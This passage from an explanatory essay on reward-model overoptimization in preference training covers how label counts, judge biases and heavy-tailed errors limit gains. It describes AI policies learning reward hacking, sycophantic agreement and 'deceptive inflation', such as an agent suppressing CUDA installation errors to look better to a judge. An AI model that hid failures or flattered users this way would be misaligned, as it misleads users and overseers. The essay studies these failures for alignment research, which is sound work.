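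They prove that for any selection method, and any achievable C of at least 16, there is some combination of judge and reward model for which the method falls short of the better policy by at least

¼ × √(C × ε²)

For instance, if ε is 0.05 and C is 1,600, the shortfall is at least ¼ × 40 × 0.05 = 0.5, which is half of the 0-to-1 scale.

This is a worst case. A typical reward model may do much better, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may be too crude a measure, which would make their bounds pessimistic. More labels also help by reducing the error ε. For a fixed C, halving ε halves the shortfall in the formula, so a low enough ε brings the shortfall down to any level the developer chooses. But how low ε must be depends on C, so a developer who knows only ε cannot tell whether the reward model is safe to optimize against.

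The selection method also matters. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n gets worse once n passes a critical value. They also describe a method that limits how strongly it favours responses the reference policy rarely produces. This method achieves the best result that the error and the coverage allow, and it does not deteriorate as n grows. They tested both methods on school mathematics problems, using the same reward model and therefore the same labels. Best-of-n became more accurate at first and then less accurate, while the other method did not decline.

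*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concludes that accuracy, or how often a reward model picks the right response, may also not be enough alone to predict overoptimization. In one case it reports, gold reward hardly fell as KL divergence grew, which suggests that the errors there behaved like independent noise, but other cases departed from that pattern.

### Whether labels only move the blind spots

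Replacing a reward model's labels, unlike adding to them, only moves its errors around. If a developer discards 10,000 comparisons and collects another 10,000 in the same way, the errors fall on different responses but are about as large as before. In the normal model, a different response wins the best-of-1,000 selection, but its expected approval is the same.

Adding labels makes the reward model's errors smaller as well as changing where they fall. In the 2022 experiment, gold reward rose once the reward models had more than about 2,000 comparisons. If more labels had only changed where the errors fell, gold reward would have been about the same at every label count.

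More labels help less with rare responses. A set of 10,000 comparisons contains at most 20,000 different responses. If the developer draws them from the reference policy, a one-in-10,000 kind of response will appear about twice, and a one-in-a-million kind probably won't appear at all. With 100,000 comparisons, the judges see the one-in-10,000 kind about 20 times and can correct the reward model's error on it. They probably still won't see the one-in-a-million kind, so the reward model has to extrapolate from other responses, and enough optimization will produce responses that exploit the errors that remain.

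A developer who buys more labels and leaves the training run unchanged can therefore expect the policy to gain more approval from human judges. This matters to anyone worried about how strongly AI systems are optimized to please people, because better labels increase the effect of the same amount of optimization.

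## Errors of the reward model and errors of the human judge

A policy can gain more human approval without doing its task any better. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. The people watching misread its movements, so even a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the false grasp.

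A bad response can get a high score because the reward model misjudges what people approve of, or because people approve of something that isn't good. Write Q for the quality of a response, B for the judge error and Z for the reward-model error. Approval is Q + B, so

proxy reward = Q + B + Z

Suppose a wrong answer has a quality of −1, but its confident tone leads judges to rate it as highly as an answer worth 1. The judge error is 2. If the reward model scores the answer 1.5, the reward-model error is 0.5. More labels can remove the reward-model error but not the judge error, because the new labels come from judges who also like the confident tone.

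### What the labels record

*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that a label shows which response a judge preferred but not why. Occasional misclicks cancel out over many labels, but if most judges share a tendency, a reward model fitted to more labels reproduces it more faithfully.

Suppose a user states a false belief, and judges prefer a response that agrees with it to one that corrects it 55% of the time. In a sample of 100 such comparisons, the standard error is 5 percentage points, and there is about one chance in seven that the correction wins more often. In a sample of 10,000, the standard error is half a point, so a reward model fitted to the sample will almost certainly reproduce the judges' mistake and favour agreement.

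Sycophancy is the habit of agreeing with users against the evidence. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that responses matching the user's views were more likely to be preferred in existing human preference data.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out what optimization does with such a preference. For a policy that maximizes average score minus λ × KL, they prove that

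change in the rate of agreement = Cov(agreement, e^(score/λ)) / average of e^(score/λ)

where the covariance and the average are over the reference policy's responses. Agreement becomes more common if agreeing responses have a larger e^(score/λ) on average than correcting ones.

In the Bradley-Terry model, a 55% preference corresponds to a score gap of about 0.20. If every agreeing response scores 0.20 more than every correction, the reference policy agrees with the false belief half the time and λ is 0.1, optimization amplifies the judges' slight preference and the resulting policy agrees 88% of the time. If the reference policy agrees only 1% of the time, the same optimization raises the rate to about 7%. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that score gaps in favour of agreement were common, and that such gaps changed the policy's behaviour in every configuration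 they tried.

The 2022 simulation could not show this effect because its gold model is right by definition. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch between the labels and what people really want is another source of overoptimization, and they call its absence the main limitation of their work. Their result that more labels lead to higher gold reward is therefore evidence about approval, and it doesn't show whether quality also improves.

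### How selection divides between quality and judge error

The normal model can include both errors. As before, the developer keeps the best of 1,000 responses and approval has a variance of 1. Suppose that quality accounts for 0.8 of this variance and judge error for 0.2, and that Q, B and Z are independent. The expected gain in each part is 3.24 times that part's variance, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy reward.

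| Var(Z) | Gain in quality | Gain in judge error | Gain in reward-model error | Gain in proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.16 | 0.29 | 5.80 | 7.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.32 | 0.58 | 0.72 | 3.62 |
| 0 | 2.59 | 0.65 | 0 | 3.24 |

Lowering the variance of the reward-model error from 4 to 0.25 doubles the gains in both quality and judge error. People who read the selected response get a better answer than before, but they overrate it by more.

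The ratio between the two gains is 4 to 1 in every row because it depends only on the judges. To raise it, a developer has to improve the judging, for example by giving judges more time or letting them look things up. If that cuts the variance of judge error from 0.2 to 0.05 while Var(Z) stays at 0.25, the gain in judge error falls from 0.58 to 0.15 and the gain in quality rises slightly, to 2.47.

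The 0.8 and 0.2 shares are only an illustration, and they might be reversed on a task that judges can hardly check. The accurate reward model in the second row would then raise quality by only 0.58 and judge error by 2.32. Better labels would still double both gains, but most of the increase would make responses look better to judges without improving their quality.

### When errors have heavy tails

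Very strong selection does not improve quality if the errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail. A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t, as with stock market returns. Kwa and colleagues count both human bias and insufficient data as sources of error, so their results apply to the total error, B + Z.

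Suppose that a response's score is its quality plus an error, that quality has a standard normal distribution, and that a response scores 10. If the error is also standard normal, the most likely explanation is a quality of 5 and an error of 5. That combination is about 70 billion times as likely as an average response (quality 0) with an error of 10. If the density of large errors instead falls only as 1/x⁴, the average response with an error of 10 becomes about 17,000 times as likely as a quality of 5 and an error of 5. If quality had the heavier tail, very high scores would mostly come from excellent responses.

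Developers often limit KL divergence to keep the policy close to responses the reward model can judge. This limit may not help if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues prove that some policy can then achieve an arbitrarily high average score with arbitrarily small KL divergence by making enormous errors slightly more common.

Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, so that one response in a billion has an error above 1,000. A policy that writes such responses 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 15. Its KL divergence from the original policy is only about 0.15 nats. If the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, no policy with that divergence could raise the average error by more than 0.55. Quality barely changes, since 99% of the responses are the same as before and the rest are no better than average.

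The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training won't necessarily find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that score and KL divergence would grow together, which could still improve quality. They also point out that a bounded score prevents the problem. But a bound has a drawback if quality also has a heavy tail, because a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. The reward models they tested appeared to have thin tails, so the theorem is mainly relevant to future models.

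A few unusually high scores can do damage even without a heavy tail. Shapira and colleagues show that optimization can reduce sycophancy at first and increase it later. Suppose every correction of a false belief scores 1. Of the responses that agree with the belief, 99% score 0 and 1% are so charming that they score 3. The reference policy agrees half the time. Weak optimization (λ = 1) lowers the rate of agreement to 30%, but stronger optimization (λ = 0.25) raises it to 97%, and nearly all of the agreeing responses are then charming ones. A developer who tested only λ = 1 would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy.

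### Judges who see only part of what happened

Even careful, unbiased judges make errors when they can't see everything the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of this case, in which the policy has access to everything that happens but the judge sees only part of it, such as a log file. The judge forms a belief about what might have happened, averages the value of the possibilities, and chooses between two logs according to the Bradley-Terry formula. A reward model fitted to these choices learns how good each run looks to the judge.

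Overestimation is the amount by which a policy's apparent value to the judge exceeds its real value, and underestimation is the amount by which it falls short. The policy that looks best to the judge shows deceptive inflation if it looks better than the truly best policy and the judge overestimates it more. It shows overjustification if the judge underestimates it less than the truly best policy but its real value is lower. When the same events always produce the same log, a policy that looks best without being best must show at least one of the two.

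In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, one of the researchers, explained the terms to Filan with the example of a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping the dirt under the couch is deceptive inflation. Overjustification is carrying the broom through the living room on every trip so that his parents can see him working, which takes longer and disturbs them while they watch television. Neither definition requires intent, and a policy can learn both behaviours by trial and error without any model of what the judge thinks.

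In one of their examples, an agent has installed graphics drivers and can go on to install CUDA, a toolkit for programming graphics processors. The drivers alone are worth 1. The total is 11 if the CUDA installation succeeds and −4 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages. A hidden failure is worth −5 because the user dislikes the concealment, but it produces the same log as stopping after the drivers.

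Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and the judge thinks a quiet log is equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. The judge then values a quiet log at −2, the average of −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for no attempt. Installing CUDA with errors visible has a real value of 3.5, and the judge values it at 3.5. Installing it with errors suppressed has a real value of only 3.0, but the judge values it at 4.5. Preference training therefore favors hiding the errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation.

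A more suspicious judge causes the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect a reward of 1. If the judge is 90% sure that a quiet log hides a failure, it values stopping at −4.4. It values trying the installation openly at −2.5, which is the real value. The policy therefore attempts an installation that will probably fail, because stopping would look suspicious. This error is called overjustification. In simulations with an artificial judge, policies trained by the standard method made the predicted choice in both cases.

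More labels would not help here. Lang and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons, so the reward-model error is zero. If another million judges read the same logs with the same beliefs, the reward model would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong value for a quiet log.

A developer who knew exactly what the judge believed could sometimes infer the real reward values from the judge's labels. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations. Standard training failed to find the best policy in all four, while training that took the judge's beliefs into account found it in three, though one of those was by luck. The method can fail because different reward functions may fit the labels equally well. For example, a successful CUDA installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the labels determine only an average value for the two cases. A reward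 function can therefore fit every label while giving an enormous value to success with errors suppressed and a correspondingly low value to success without suppression.

The model is a simplification, since real judges don't average over every possible history of a computer. The researchers consider their assumptions generous and expect the problems in practice to be at least as bad. Emmons told Filan that the same tension probably arises in any process that maximizes how good people believe the outcome is. He suggested giving judges better tools for finding out what the system did. Such tools take money to build and time to use, so a developer may have to choose between more labels and better-informed ones.

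### Whether an inaccurate reward model shields people

If better labels help a policy exploit the judges' mistakes, a bad reward model might protect people, because a policy trained against it would mostly learn to exploit errors that no person makes and would learn little about what misleads people.

One argument is that a policy needs an accurate model of human weaknesses to exploit them, and a small label budget can't supply one. The normal model gives this argument some support. When the reward-model error has a variance of 4, it accounts for 80% of the gain in proxy reward, and judge error for only 4%. When that variance is 0.25, the share from judge error rises to 16%.

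Some reward model errors would be useless for manipulating people. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes text that gets high scores although it means nothing to a reader. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models also favour the familiar writing styles of certain language models, regardless of the quality of the response.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) compared the preferences of reward models and people. A language model rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each of 100 pairs of responses per feature. On jargon and vagueness, four reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. A policy that learned to be vague and technical to score higher on these reward models would have produced responses that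 most of the judges liked less.

One reply is that the protection comes from making the policy less useful. In the normal model, the inaccurate reward model halves the gains in both judge error and quality. A developer who notices that the chatbot writes gibberish will stop training earlier or get a better reward model. People would then lose the protection when the product became good enough to use.

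A second reply is that reward models and people share some weaknesses. The calculation above assumes that Z is independent of B. But a reward model learns from people's choices and may exaggerate their mistakes. Suppose it counts judge error twice, so that

proxy reward = Q + 2B + other errors

and suppose the total variance of the reward-model error is still 4. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses now yields a gain of 0.56 in judge error, almost as much as with the accurate reward model. The gain in quality is only 1.12. People get the worse responses of the inaccurate reward model without its protection.

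List formatting fits this pattern. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none. In the controlled comparisons, the reward models chose the list version 89.5% of the time and disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of pairs. A preference for lists is a mild weakness, and lists are sometimes clearer. The results for flattery are harder to interpret. The reward models chose flattering versions about as often as people did, though not always in the same pairs. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose them 75% to 85% of the time, while people split about evenly. The flattery in these tests was crude (one example praised the user's "insightful question"), so people might well be more susceptible to subtler flattery.

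Even the reward models' bias toward jargon may have begun with a slight preference among people. In the training data, when only one of two responses contained jargon, people chose that response 54.4% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues suspect that reward models learn misleading cues from imbalances like this one. Jargon might have been more common in good answers without being the reason people preferred them.

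The evidence therefore supports the shielding argument for some errors and contradicts it for others, but it doesn't show how the balance shifts as optimization gets stronger. If optimization leads to gibberish, the text is useless but won't persuade anyone. However, *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* notes that most known cases of reward hacking, in which a policy exploits flaws in its reward, involve readable text. Such text can exploit a weakness that people share with the reward model.

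Developers' own checks also weaken the protection over time. People who review a policy's responses notice gibberish and needless jargon, and the developer can then correct the reward model. They are much less likely to notice a response that has fooled them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias redirects optimization towards others, and lists length and agreement with the user among the things that human judges reward. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization but doesn't eliminate it, and that errors can carry over between automated judges from different model families. Repeated corrections may therefore leave a reward model whose remaining errors are mostly ones that its human reviewers share.

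## How much optimization a given number of labels can support

The number of labels does not stop a developer from optimizing, but it does limit how much approval the optimization can earn. Aouad and colleagues combined the two quantities in one formula. With M comparisons and a KL divergence budget of K nats, the largest achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√(min{log M, K})

The limit is the smaller of K and log M. It is K when a developer has plenty of labels but optimizes only a little, and log M when the developer has few labels and trains for a long time. In the second case, extra labels raise the limit very slowly because it grows with the logarithm of the number of labels.

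### The model behind the formula

The formula comes from a deliberately simple model with a large pool of possible responses. Each response has a gold reward drawn independently from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ, so knowing one response's reward doesn't help predict another's. The developer picks M pairs of responses without knowing anything about the rewards, and the judge compares the two responses in each pair. The reference policy doesn't depend on the rewards either, so its average reward is the average of the pool. The optimized policy can use the labels in any way, as long as its average KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

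Only part of the pool is relevant to any one prompt. The overlap parameter p is the chance that a given response is a sensible answer to a given prompt, so it measures how useful the labels from one prompt are for another. Aouad and colleagues prove that the gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 1, every label is useful for every prompt. The calculations below use that value except where another is given.

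### The two halves of the proof

The proof finds one limit from K and another from M. Both hold, so the lower one applies.

The first half ignores the labels and allows the policy to know everything about the rewards. A general inequality from information theory limits how far an average can rise when a probability distribution moves by K nats. For any positive number t,

t × gain ≤ K + log [ average of e^(t × (reward − average reward)) ]

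where the average on the right is over the reference policy's responses. Their rewards follow a normal distribution, for which the logarithm equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives the tightest limit, σ√(2K). At a KL divergence of 8 nats, for example, no policy can gain more than 4 standard deviations, however many labels the developer has. The curves that Gao and colleagues fitted to their simulation also use the square root of KL divergence.

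The second half does not involve K. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. Because rewards are unrelated, the labels carry no information about the other responses, and choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The best the policy can do is choose the best labelled response, or an unlabelled one if every labelled response is below average.

Write Z for the gain from that choice, which is either zero or the best labelled response's advantage over the average. For any positive t, e^(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of e^(t × advantage) over all the labelled responses. Each term in the sum averages e^(t²σ²/2), so the average of e^(tZ) is at most (1 + 2M) × e^(t²σ²/2). The exponential of an average never exceeds the average of the exponentials, so taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

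average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2M)/t + tσ²/2

This has the same form as before, with log(1 + 2M) in place of K, and the best t gives a limit of σ√(2 log(1 + 2M)). The argument would hold even if each label revealed the exact rewards of both responses, so it covers noisy judges as well as perfect ones.

Aouad and colleagues also show how to come fairly close to the limit. With 20,000 labels, a developer can take 200 responses and have the judge compare every pair, which uses 19,900 comparisons. If the judge is consistent, these comparisons rank all 200 responses. The best of 200 responses is on average 2.75 standard deviations above the mean, while the theoretical limit is 4.60. With a very large number of labels, this approach achieves at least about 71% of the limit.

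### What ten times as many labels would gain

If we leave out the constants, the ceiling on approval grows as the square root of log M, where M is the number of labels. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels raises log M from 9.9 to 12.2 and its square root from 3.15 to 3.49, so the ceiling rises by about 11%. Another tenfold increase, to 2 million, adds about 9%. Doubling the ceiling for 20,000 labels would take about 1.6 × 10^17 labels, because log M would have to quadruple.

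If labels became ten times cheaper, a developer could therefore buy ten times as many but gain only slightly more approval, provided the label budget was limiting the gain. If K was the smaller quantity, the extra labels would not raise the ceiling.

The formula also gives a rough stopping point. With 20,000 labels, optimization beyond about 10 nats gains nothing with the judge, and with 200,000 labels the limit is about 12 nats. In best-of-n, those distances correspond to about 54,000 and 540,000 responses per prompt, so the useful n is roughly proportional to the number of labels, M. In the example with 200 ranked responses, however, the policy reaches its best possible result at log 200, or 5.3 nats, which is about half of log M.

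Labels that transfer poorly between prompts lower the ceiling. If p is 0.01, 20,000 labels are worth only 200 to any one prompt, and log(pM) is 5.3 instead of 9.9. Collecting ten times as many labels then raises the ceiling by about 20%, so extra labels help a developer more when existing labels transfer poorly.

### Why approval can fall instead of levelling off

In the formula, approval reaches a plateau, so optimizing beyond log M wastes compute but does no harm. In the simulation by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward eventually fell, and this difference comes from the reward model.

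The theory uses an ideal proxy, which scores each response at its expected gold reward given the labels, so any policy's proxy reward equals its gold reward on average. A larger K gives the policy more options without removing any, so the highest attainable proxy reward cannot fall, and neither can the corresponding gold reward. Unlabelled responses get an average score, so optimization does not favour them over a response known to be good.

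Developers don't have this ideal proxy. Suppose a response wins its only comparison. If the judge is consistent and the rival was drawn at random, the winner's expected reward is 0.56 standard deviations above average, and the ideal proxy gives it that score. In standard Bradley-Terry fitting, however, a higher score for the winner always makes its one victory more probable, so only the network and its training limit the score. A response with a single lucky win can therefore score higher than one that won 95 comparisons out of 100, and strong optimization will find such overrated responses.

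*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that standard fitting can fail however many labels there are. In a problem with four possible responses, a policy that always picks the one with the highest fitted score has an expected reward at least 0.1 below the best possible, for any number of comparisons above one. The paper also analyzes a pessimistic method, which gives each policy the lowest value that is still plausible given the labels, and so penalizes responses about which the labels provide little information. On the same problem, this method's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of comparisons.

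### Which differences the labels cover

The pessimistic method works only if the labels cover the right differences between responses. Zhu and colleagues assume that reward is a weighted sum of d known features, such as length or accuracy, whose weights the reward model has to learn. The error in the weights is proportional to √(d/M), but only for features that differed within the compared pairs. If the best policy's responses stand out in some feature, the comparisons must include enough pairs that differ in it.

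If many of a developer's pairs differ in length but only 1% differ in accuracy, each by one unit, the coverage term in Zhu and colleagues' bound is 10 for accuracy. This term multiplies √(d/M), so 20,000 labels determine the value of accuracy only as well as 200 labels would if every pair differed in accuracy. If no pair differs in accuracy, no number of labels can determine its value. Zhu and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, no method can improve on this dependence in general. Their analysis also supports the common practice of penalizing distance from the reference policy.

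Huang and colleagues show where the turning point comes for best-of-n. As before, ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the reference policy's responses, and C is large when the reference policy rarely writes the responses the developer wants. On a scale from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants, best-of-n falls short of the better policy by at most

C × log(1/ε) / n + ε × √n

The first term shrinks as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a response as good as the better policy's. The second grows because a larger sample contains rarer responses, on which the reward model may be badly wrong. A reward model with an average error of ε can still have an error of ε√n on one response in n.

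For example, if C is 10 and ε is 0.01, the two terms are equal at n = 277 and add up to 0.33. At n = 2,770 the total is 0.54. If ε is halved to 0.005, the terms are equal at n = 483 and add up to 0.22. A more accurate reward model therefore supports more optimization and gives a better result. But Huang and colleagues note that the turning point may be impossible to know in practice, especially for an individual prompt.

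Their result also suggests a logarithmic rule if ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√M. The best n then grows roughly as the cube root of M, and the matching KL divergence grows as a third of log M. Ten times as many labels would support about 0.8 nats of extra optimization, compared with 2.3 nats under the formula of Aouad and colleagues. The two analyses make different assumptions and give different amounts, but in both, useful optimization grows only with the logarithm of the number of labels.

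Huang and colleagues propose an alternative to best-of-n that is also pessimistic. It makes a response more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, whereas under the usual KL penalty the increase is exponential. With a penalty weight of 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, the proportional rule can make a response roughly ten times as likely as before, compared with up to 22,000 times for the exponential rule. A single overrated response can therefore do much less damage under the proportional rule.

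Their school mathematics tests included Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 responses per question. With a weak 1.4-billion-parameter reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With a stronger 7-billion-parameter reward model, the two methods performed similarly, raising accuracy by 13.1% and 12.4% respectively. The reward models came from different developers, so the results don't isolate the effect of label count.

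### The experiment on the joint law

Aouad and colleagues varied the number of labels directly. Their gold model, a reward model with 70 billion parameters, labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena users. Each prompt had 600 responses in 300 separate pairs, for a total of 300,000 comparisons. They fitted proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters to between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons.

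They tested each proxy on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each label count, they tried best-of-n at many values of n up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold reward. They didn't train a policy, but they also tried exponential tilting, which reweights the same responses to approximate the policy that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally reach.

To compare possible laws, they fitted a straight line to the peak gain against each of four functions of M, using ten label counts. The table gives R², the share of the variation in peak gain that each line explains, for six of their ten settings.

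| Proxy size | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
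| 4 billion | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but it is much less clear whether the gain follows √(log M) or log M. With the smallest proxy, log M fits very slightly better when the labels are noisy, but the difference is not statistically significant, and exact labels don't separate the two either. With larger proxies and exact labels, √(log M) fits better, and the differences are statistically significant. The researchers made the noisy labels by drawing each choice at random with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. They suspect that it would take more data for this noise to average out.

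The two functions are hard to tell apart because √(log M) is almost linear in log M over this range. If the two curves matched at 600 and 300,000 labels, the gains they predict from 600 to 3 billion labels would differ by only about 18%. Under either law, a developer deciding how many labels to buy can expect each tenfold increase to add a similar amount of approval.

The experiment does not confirm the 11% figure. The fitted lines could start at any height, so they test the shape of the growth but not its size relative to the total gain. If the gain at 20,000 labels was small, a tenfold increase in labels could raise it by much more than 11%. The largest set of labels might also have supported more optimization than the researchers applied, since best-of-8,192 corresponds to about 8 nats and log M for that set is 12.6.

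### How the assumptions affect the result

The least realistic assumption is that the rewards of different responses are unrelated. The test used responses to new prompts, so none of them had been labelled. In the model, labels give no information about unlabelled responses, so the gain should have been zero. Even on labelled responses, the expected gain would have stopped at 0.56 standard deviations however many pairs there were, because each response appeared in only one pair and nothing distinguished one winner from another. The proxies must therefore have learned something general about which responses the gold model scores highly, so the experiment supports the shape of the curve but not the model's explanation for it.

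The limit would be higher if the rewards of different responses were related. If a judge's preferences depend on a few features, as in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, a moderate number of labels can determine the weights on those features well enough to rank responses that nobody has judged. The second half of the proof then no longer holds, and K alone may set the limit. But generalization also means that approval can fall, as when a reward model learns from short answers that longer is always better.

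Pretraining pushes the result in the same direction. In the model, a developer with no labels can gain nothing. A real reward model usually starts as a language model trained on a great deal of human writing, including people's opinions of what they read, so it may predict some preferences before it is trained on any labels. This would raise the gain from small label budgets and make the size of the budget less important. The experiment includes some of this effect because its proxies were pretrained. Pretraining doesn't guarantee the effect, though. The proxies of Gao and colleagues also began as language models and were hardly better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons. Still, because pretraining can help, the argument from costly feedback can't rely on a small label budget to show that a system has learned little about people.

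Assuming that the developer chooses pairs in advance lowers the achievable gain, because an adaptive method such as a knockout tournament could find the best of 20,001 responses with 20,000 exact comparisons. Such a method would bring the result closer to the ceiling but would not raise the ceiling, which already allows for a perfect choice among 2M responses.

The results probably look better with simulated judges than they would with people. The gold model has one fixed set of preferences and may resemble its proxies, while people disagree with one another and are sometimes inconsistent. In the theory, noise doesn't change the upper limit but can reduce the gain a developer can be sure of reaching. Assuming normally distributed rewards has a similar effect, since the gold rewards had a longer tail on the low side. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences, policy training and other reward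 distributions as subjects for further work.

### When too little information does harm

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, reach a more worrying conclusion from a similar model. They consider a very capable agent that maximizes a reward fixed in advance and based only on outcomes. They ask how many bits of information about the designer's preferences this reward must contain to keep the agent's performance above a safety threshold. A choice between two options supplies at most one bit, so the designer needs at least as many of these labels as bits.

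The minimum number of labels is the product of two factors. The first grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The second grows as any particular outcome becomes harder to bring about, because the designer must also identify safe alternatives in case the preferred outcome is out of reach. If the safety threshold is 0.5 and the model's baseline for optimizing an unrelated reward is 0.01, the first factor is about 2.3 bits. If even the most attainable outcome is also within reach only one time in a million, the designer needs at least 2.3 million labels.

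Optimizing hard with too few labels does harm in Marklund and colleagues' model but only stops helping in Aouad and colleagues' model, because the two make different assumptions about what happens by default. Aouad and colleagues assume that an unlabelled response is, on average, as good as what the reference policy writes. Marklund and colleagues assume that most outcomes a capable agent could cause are much worse than what happens without it, so an agent that optimizes hard with little information gives up a fairly good starting point for something that is probably bad. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information can improve on the starting point if optimization is weak enough. In their model, a designer who cannot supply enough information has to limit what the agent can do.

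Marklund and colleagues' main theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are unrelated. They extend it to cases where groups of outcomes share the same reward. This sharing can lower the number of labels needed, but they argue that the number would often still be too high to be practical. Both results apply only to a reward fixed before the agent begins to act. They suggest that a designer could reduce the burden by continuing to give feedback while watching what the agent does.

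## Fresh labels collected while the policy trains

A developer can collect some labels after optimization begins. On-policy labels are judgments of responses that the current policy has just written, so they cover the responses that optimization has made common. Labels on the reference policy's responses include few of these.

In the earlier example, the reward model gives its highest score to a bad kind of response that the reference policy writes once in 10,000 times. The first 10,000 comparisons contain about two of these responses, but they make up 63% of the responses selected by best-of-10,000. If people labeled just 100 comparisons between selected responses, about 126 of the 200 responses would be bad. Those 100 labels would do more to correct the error than the first 10,000 did, because about 47 of them would compare a bad response with an ordinary one.

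### How the loop works

On-policy labelling begins with the usual three steps of preference training, but the developer trains the policy for only a limited time and then enters a loop:

1. The trained policy writes new pairs of responses, and judges compare them.
2. The developer fits a new reward model, usually to the old and new comparisons together.
3. Training continues against the new reward model, starting either from the current policy or from the reference policy again. The developer then returns to step 1.

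Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) say in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* that some developers repeat the loop every week. They add that Meta began with 1.5 million publicly available comparisons for its language model Llama 2 and kept them in the mixture throughout.

In the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, labelling and training ran continuously instead of in rounds. For the simulated robots, a quarter of the labels came from an untrained policy. After that, the labelling rate fell in proportion to 2/(T + 2), where T is the number of frames of experience in millions. It fell to half its starting value after 2 million frames and a tenth after 18 million. The number of labels collected during training therefore grows as log(1 + T/2), so a run of 200 million frames needs only about 1.9 times as many as a run of 20 million. The researchers wanted a reward model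 that was good from the start but could adapt as the policy reached new situations. In the Atari games, they fitted the reward model to only the latest 3,000 labels, to give new ones enough weight.

### Collecting labels early or throughout

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the labels at the beginning. A program that knew the true score made the comparisons, 700 for each robotics task and at least 5,000 for each game. Policies trained this way did poorly. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward, and maximizing that part sometimes produced bizarre behaviour. In Pong, a simple tennis game, some policies learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and kept the same rally going endlessly. A likely reason is that an untrained player loses nearly every point, so the early clips showed many misses and few winning shots.

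*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared two policies trained with identical settings and roughly equal numbers of labels. The first policy's reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from models not yet trained on preferences. The second policy's reward model learned from about 15,000 of those, plus 15,000 comparisons of responses selected by best-of-n and 15,000 of responses from optimized policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of the on-policy and best-of-n labels, but both kinds cover high-scoring responses that the first set mostly lacked.

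Fresh labels become harder to learn from as the policy improves. A reward model trained on all of this data predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for the original responses, 70% for the best-of-n responses and 67% for those from optimized policies. Optimization also makes a policy's responses less varied, so Bai and colleagues collected responses from several versions of the policy at once.

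The question that labelers answer also matters. At an earlier stage of the same project, many policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Their harmlessness scores had reached the upper edge of the range in the comparison data. The researchers had collected that data by asking crowdworkers to pick the more harmful of two responses, so the labels showed what to avoid but gave little information about what an excellent answer to a difficult request would look like. More labels of the same kind would not have filled that gap, even if they were on-policy. The researchers planned to ask crowdworkers for the best response instead.

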